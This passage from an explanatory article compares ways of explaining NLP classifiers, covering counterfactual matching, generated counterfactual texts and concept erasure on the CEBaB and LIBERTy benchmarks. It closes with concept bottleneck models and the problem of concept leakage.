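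### How the explanation methods did in 2022

To score a method, Abraham and colleagues compared its predicted effect m with the real effect y in three ways:

- the distance between them, ‖y − m‖
- the cosine distance, 1 − (y · m) / (‖y‖ ‖m‖), which ignores size and is 0 if the direction is right
- the difference in size, | ‖y‖ − ‖m‖ |

Suppose a method predicts (−0.10, −0.20, +0.30) for the friendly waiter. The three errors are 0.25, 0.00 and 0.25. The method predicts the right direction but too small a change.

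These are the errors for the BERT classifier with five classes, where lower is better.

| Method | Distance | Cosine distance | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Difference of group averages | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
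| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |

Matching on concept labels was meant as a simple baseline, but no other method did clearly better overall. It finds a real review that has the labels the edited review should have, and uses the classifier's output for that review instead. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four labels, then changes one label. The difference of group averages compares all reviews with good service to all reviews with bad service, so it also picks up any difference in the food.

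INLP is a form of concept erasure, which removes a concept from the activations and records how the output changes. It repeats the subtraction used in amnesic probing, training a new linear classifier each time, until no linear classifier can detect the concept. CausaLM instead removes the concept by training a new copy of the network. Both methods are better suited to removing an opinion about the service than to changing it from bad to good.

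TCAV did no better than random guessing on direction, but the test suited it badly. Abraham and colleagues used the slopes themselves, which describe tiny steps rather than whole rewrites, instead of counting how many were positive. They also gave TCAV no information about whether an edit made the service better or worse. A method that always predicts the effect of an improvement will be right for half of the edits and predict the opposite direction for the other half, which gives an average cosine distance of 1.

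TCAV's two other errors, 0.82 and 0.78, are nearly equal, which suggests that its predictions were close to zero and the real effects averaged about 0.8 in size. If so, always predicting "no change" would give a distance of about 0.8, as good as nearly every result in the table. Most of these methods would then have added little when both direction and size counted.

### Finding a similar text or writing a new one

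The simple baseline worked well enough to suggest searching for better matches or having a language model write the counterfactual text. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* tested both improvements on the same reviews.

Matching compares activations. For a review x with bad service, it picks the review with good service whose activations φ are most similar:

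match(x) = the x′ with good service that maximises cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

The researchers trained φ for this purpose by pulling each review towards rewritten versions in which only the service had changed, and pushing it away from versions in which something else had. ChatGPT wrote these versions, but the finished method doesn't need a language model, which makes it up to 1,000 times faster than generating a new text for every explanation.

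The table gives the average of the three errors over five classifiers.

| Source of the counterfactual text | Average error |
|---|---|
| T5, a small language model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 |
| Matching with the specially trained φ | 0.52 |
| Matching on concept labels | 0.58 |
| Random review with the right value | 0.66 |
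| Matching with a φ trained to predict star ratings | 0.66 |

Generated texts performed much better. But when the researchers added the human edits to the reviews available for matching, the error of their matching method fell to 0.09. Much of its error therefore came from a lack of suitable reviews, because few restaurants get two reviews that differ only in the service.

Averaging over several reviews reduced every method's error. The error of random matching fell from 0.66 with one random review to 0.54 with ten, although the ten reviews were no more similar to the original.

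### LIBERTy and its causal graph

Toker and colleagues object that a human edit is only a guess about how a text would have read if something had been different. In LIBERTy they control the process that produces the texts, so they can rerun it with one thing changed. The texts are job applications, interviews with nurses and posts describing symptoms. The classifier has to rate the applicant, predict whether the nurse will experience violence at work, or identify the disease.

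A causal graph records which concepts influence which others, and an equation sets the value of each concept. In the job applications, work experience depends on age group A and education E:

W = round(0.5A + 0.3E + noise), kept between 0 and 2

An applicant in the middle age group (A = 1) with a bachelor's degree (E = 1) and a noise value of 0.2 has a sum of 1.0, which stands for 6 to 10 years of experience. If the applicant has a doctorate instead (E = 3) and the noise stays the same, the sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2, or 11 to 25 years. Changing education therefore changes experience too, and both changes appear in the new text.

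GPT-4o turns the values into a personal statement. It is given a persona, such as a marketer who once interrupted a family dinner to explain a new testing strategy, and a template that sets the order of topics. The persona and template stay the same when a concept changes. The researchers also removed randomness from GPT-4o's choice of words, because otherwise a second run could produce a completely different story. The three datasets contain between 932 and 1,317 pairs of texts.

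Thirteen annotators judged a sample. They could find or infer 94% of the concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the job applications. They rated the rewritten texts 4.44 out of 5 for how plausible they were as versions by the same person.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

LIBERTy scores each method in two ways. Error distance is the average of the three errors from CEBaB, so the prediction for the friendly waiter would score 0.17. Order-faithfulness measures whether the method puts the effects of different changes in the right order.

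Suppose one version of a review has a friendly waiter and another has lousy decor. One subtracts the real effect of the first change from that of the second, does the same for the predicted effects, and checks whether the two differences have the same sign.

| | Unfavourable | Mixed | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect, friendly waiter | −0.15 | −0.35 | +0.50 |
| Real effect, lousy decor | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
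| Real difference | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.60 |
| Predicted effect, friendly waiter | −0.10 | −0.20 | +0.30 |
| Predicted effect, lousy decor | +0.15 | −0.25 | +0.10 |
| Predicted difference | −0.25 | +0.05 | +0.20 |

The signs agree for two classes out of three, so order-faithfulness is 0.67. Guessing the signs would give about 0.5 on average. Because the measure ignores size, it is fairer to methods whose scores aren't predictions of a change in probability.

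The idea comes from the 2023 matching study, which proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals rank average effects correctly if the approximate texts receive, on average, the same predictions as true counterfactual texts would. Experiments are needed to show whether a language model writes such texts.

### Results for eight methods and five models

Toker and colleagues explained three small models they had trained on the tasks (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and two that received only instructions (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o). All five models are now old. Seven of the eight explanation methods could predict effects on single texts.

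| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on fine-tuned representations | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching on pre-trained representations | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactual texts | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

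The best method on LIBERTy uses the activations of a DeBERTa network trained on the same task as the classifier. Toker and colleagues suggest that this training makes neighbouring texts better matches. But on CEBaB, matches chosen using a network trained to predict star ratings were no better than random reviews. Such a network places texts with the same rating close together, so the nearest review with good service will tend to have the same rating as the original, and the estimated effect will be too small. It is unclear why this didn't happen on LIBERTy.

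Part of the method's lead may come from its resemblance to the models it explained. Its error distance was 0.16 and its order-faithfulness 0.88 when it explained the DeBERTa classifier. For GPT-4o, it scored 0.48 and 0.70, only slightly better than the 0.52 and 0.68 of matching on predicted concept probabilities. Results for other large commercial models will probably be closer to those for GPT-4o.

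LEACE is a newer concept erasure method that removes all linearly readable information about a concept in one step. It may have done poorly here because of how Toker and colleagues applied it. By their description, they used the last layer's activations to work out what to remove, then removed it from the embeddings at the bottom of the network. The same concept generally has different directions in different layers, so this test is weak evidence about how well concept erasure works.

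The eighth method combines TCAV's concept vectors with ConceptSHAP. Toker and colleagues used it only to rank concepts by overall importance, and they show two of these rankings.

| | Three most influential concepts | Top three according to TCAV with ConceptSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Violence at work, Qwen-2.5 | gender, department, age | gender, race, seniority |
| Disease, DeBERTa | light sensitivity, facial pain, dizziness | dizziness, nasal congestion, weakness |

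The method found one of the three concepts each time, while picking three of the seven at random would find 1.3 on average. Its order-faithfulness for these rankings also averaged below 0.5 on all three datasets. But the method was at a disadvantage for two reasons. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to recovering correct decisions, which may differ from the concept's effect on the output. TCAV's vectors separate texts that have a concept from texts that don't, which doesn't suit a concept like age, because every applicant has one.

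### Why generated texts won one test and lost the other

On CEBaB, using texts written by language models gave roughly half the error of the best matching method. On LIBERTy, rankings of the changes based on such texts were no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues attribute this difference to how each benchmark obtains its reference texts. CEBaB's workers changed a few words in a short review, and a language model given the same task makes similar edits. They argue that a method can therefore score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, whereas LIBERTy requires a text that follows from its equations.

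This is plausible for the job applications. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the rewrites without being given the equations. If it changed a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, it had no information that the applicant should also gain several years of experience. One might even expect the applicant to have less experience, since a doctorate takes years that could have been spent working.

But the explanation can't be complete, because generated texts did worst on the posts about symptoms, where Gemini has little to infer. Only light sensitivity and nasal congestion influence another symptom in those posts, yet the error distance was 0.67 and order-faithfulness was 0.36. For Llama 3.1, order-faithfulness was 0.10, far below what random signs would give, possibly because many predicted differences were exactly zero and so couldn't agree in sign with a real difference.

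The comparison also slightly favoured matching. The matching methods averaged over three texts, while the generator apparently wrote one. Toker and colleagues also used a prompt they call the best of four, but another did slightly better in their own comparison on job applications (0.54 and 0.58, against 0.57 and 0.54). Neither point is likely to explain the whole gap.

The two benchmarks also measure different things. LIBERTy measures the total effect of a concept, including everything else that changes as a result. In its job applications, gender influences education, and education influences almost everything else. A classifier that ignored gender would still show an effect of gender, because the rewritten applicant may have a different degree. An applicant who suspects discrimination wants to know the direct effect, that is, whether the score would change if only the stated gender did.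 A small edit is the better counterfactual text for measuring that.

This matters for another LIBERTy finding, that the two models without task training responded less to race, gender and age. Toker and colleagues credit the companies' efforts to reduce bias. Their measure adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. For GPT-4o and race, it was 0.42 in the job applications but 0.72 in the interviews with nurses, higher than for any of the three trained models. Llama's values in the interviews were between 0.21 and 0.23 for every concept, including department, so it seems to have responded weakly to everything and shows no sign of special treatment for demographic concepts.

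### What synthetic texts and assumed graphs limit

One rewritten job application changes more than the concept being tested. The applicant is a 41-year-old Black woman with nine years in digital marketing, and the rewrite is meant to change only her socioeconomic status, from low to medium. In the original, she has succeeded "despite coming from a low socioeconomic background". In the new version, her "medium socioeconomic background" has given her a strong work ethic. She also leads teams in the new version, which the original doesn't mention, so if a classifier rates it higher, the leadership may be the reason.

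LIBERTy still defines the whole difference as the effect of socioeconomic status, because GPT-4o is part of the process that produces the texts. The reference is therefore exact for this process, but it isn't necessarily the effect a reader would understand from the concept's name.

LIBERTy's texts often state concepts outright, though hardly anyone would describe their own background as "medium socioeconomic". Small classifiers could identify the concepts' values with 90% to 96% accuracy, and matching on predicted concepts depends on these classifiers. In real applications, class and ethnicity may show only in a school's name or a hobby, so matching would probably work less well.

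The equations are assumptions too. The equation for education codes race as a number from 0 to 3 and adds 0.4 of a level for each step, so changing an applicant from Black to Asian raises education by about one level. Toker and colleagues reply that the graph needn't match the world, because an explanation only has to match the model it explains. This is right for any single measurement, but they also want to learn which methods to use on real texts. The ranking of methods depends on the texts, since it changed between CEBaB and LIBERTy. Anyone who plans to use a method on real job applications should therefore also test it on a few hundred of them, edited by hand.

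### Classifiers that must name concepts first

Another approach is to build a classifier that has to use named concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a score for each concept and then predicts the class from those scores alone. If g produces the concept scores and h the class, training minimises an objective that *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives as the class error plus a weighted sum of the concept errors:

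L(h(g(x)), y) + α Σ L(g(x)ᵢ, cᵢ)

In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, Tan, Cheng and colleagues apply this to BERT and similar networks with a method called C3M. They start with human labels, such as those for food and service in CEBaB, and have ChatGPT suggest further concepts and label them. Training then blends pairs of examples to reduce the effect of ChatGPT's mistakes. If the model scores the service wrongly, a user can correct that score and get a new prediction. The last step is linear, so each concept score has a fixed weight. This means that noise can't count in favour of a bar and against a romantic restaurant. The model can still handle a phrase like "not a good meal", because the network can turn it into a negative score for food before the linear step.

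Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticise C3M for using too many concepts and relying on human labels and ChatGPT. Their method, CT-CBM, uses a smaller language model to list the topics of each text, then groups similar topics into concepts. It adds concepts to the bottleneck in stages, favouring those that are important to the original classifier and easy to detect in its activations. At each stage it also trains a second version with an extra channel for unnamed information, and it stops when the version without this channel does about as well. The detection test favours common concepts because it always marks the half of the texts with the highest values as containing the concept. If only 5% of the texts contain it, at most a tenth of the marked texts can be correct, and the F1 score can't exceed 0.18.

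Even a bottleneck can let unnamed information through, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the score for good service is 0.61 when the decor is also good and 0.59 when it isn't. A reader would take both scores to mean "good service", but the last step can use the difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes an image model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". Leakage doesn't reduce accuracy, so it is easy to miss. One measure, used in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the concept's true value does. One of the four image models tested scored almost zero, but only because it predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts. For text, CEBaB's edited reviews offer a simple check, because the score for service should stay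 the same when a worker has changed only what the review says about the food.
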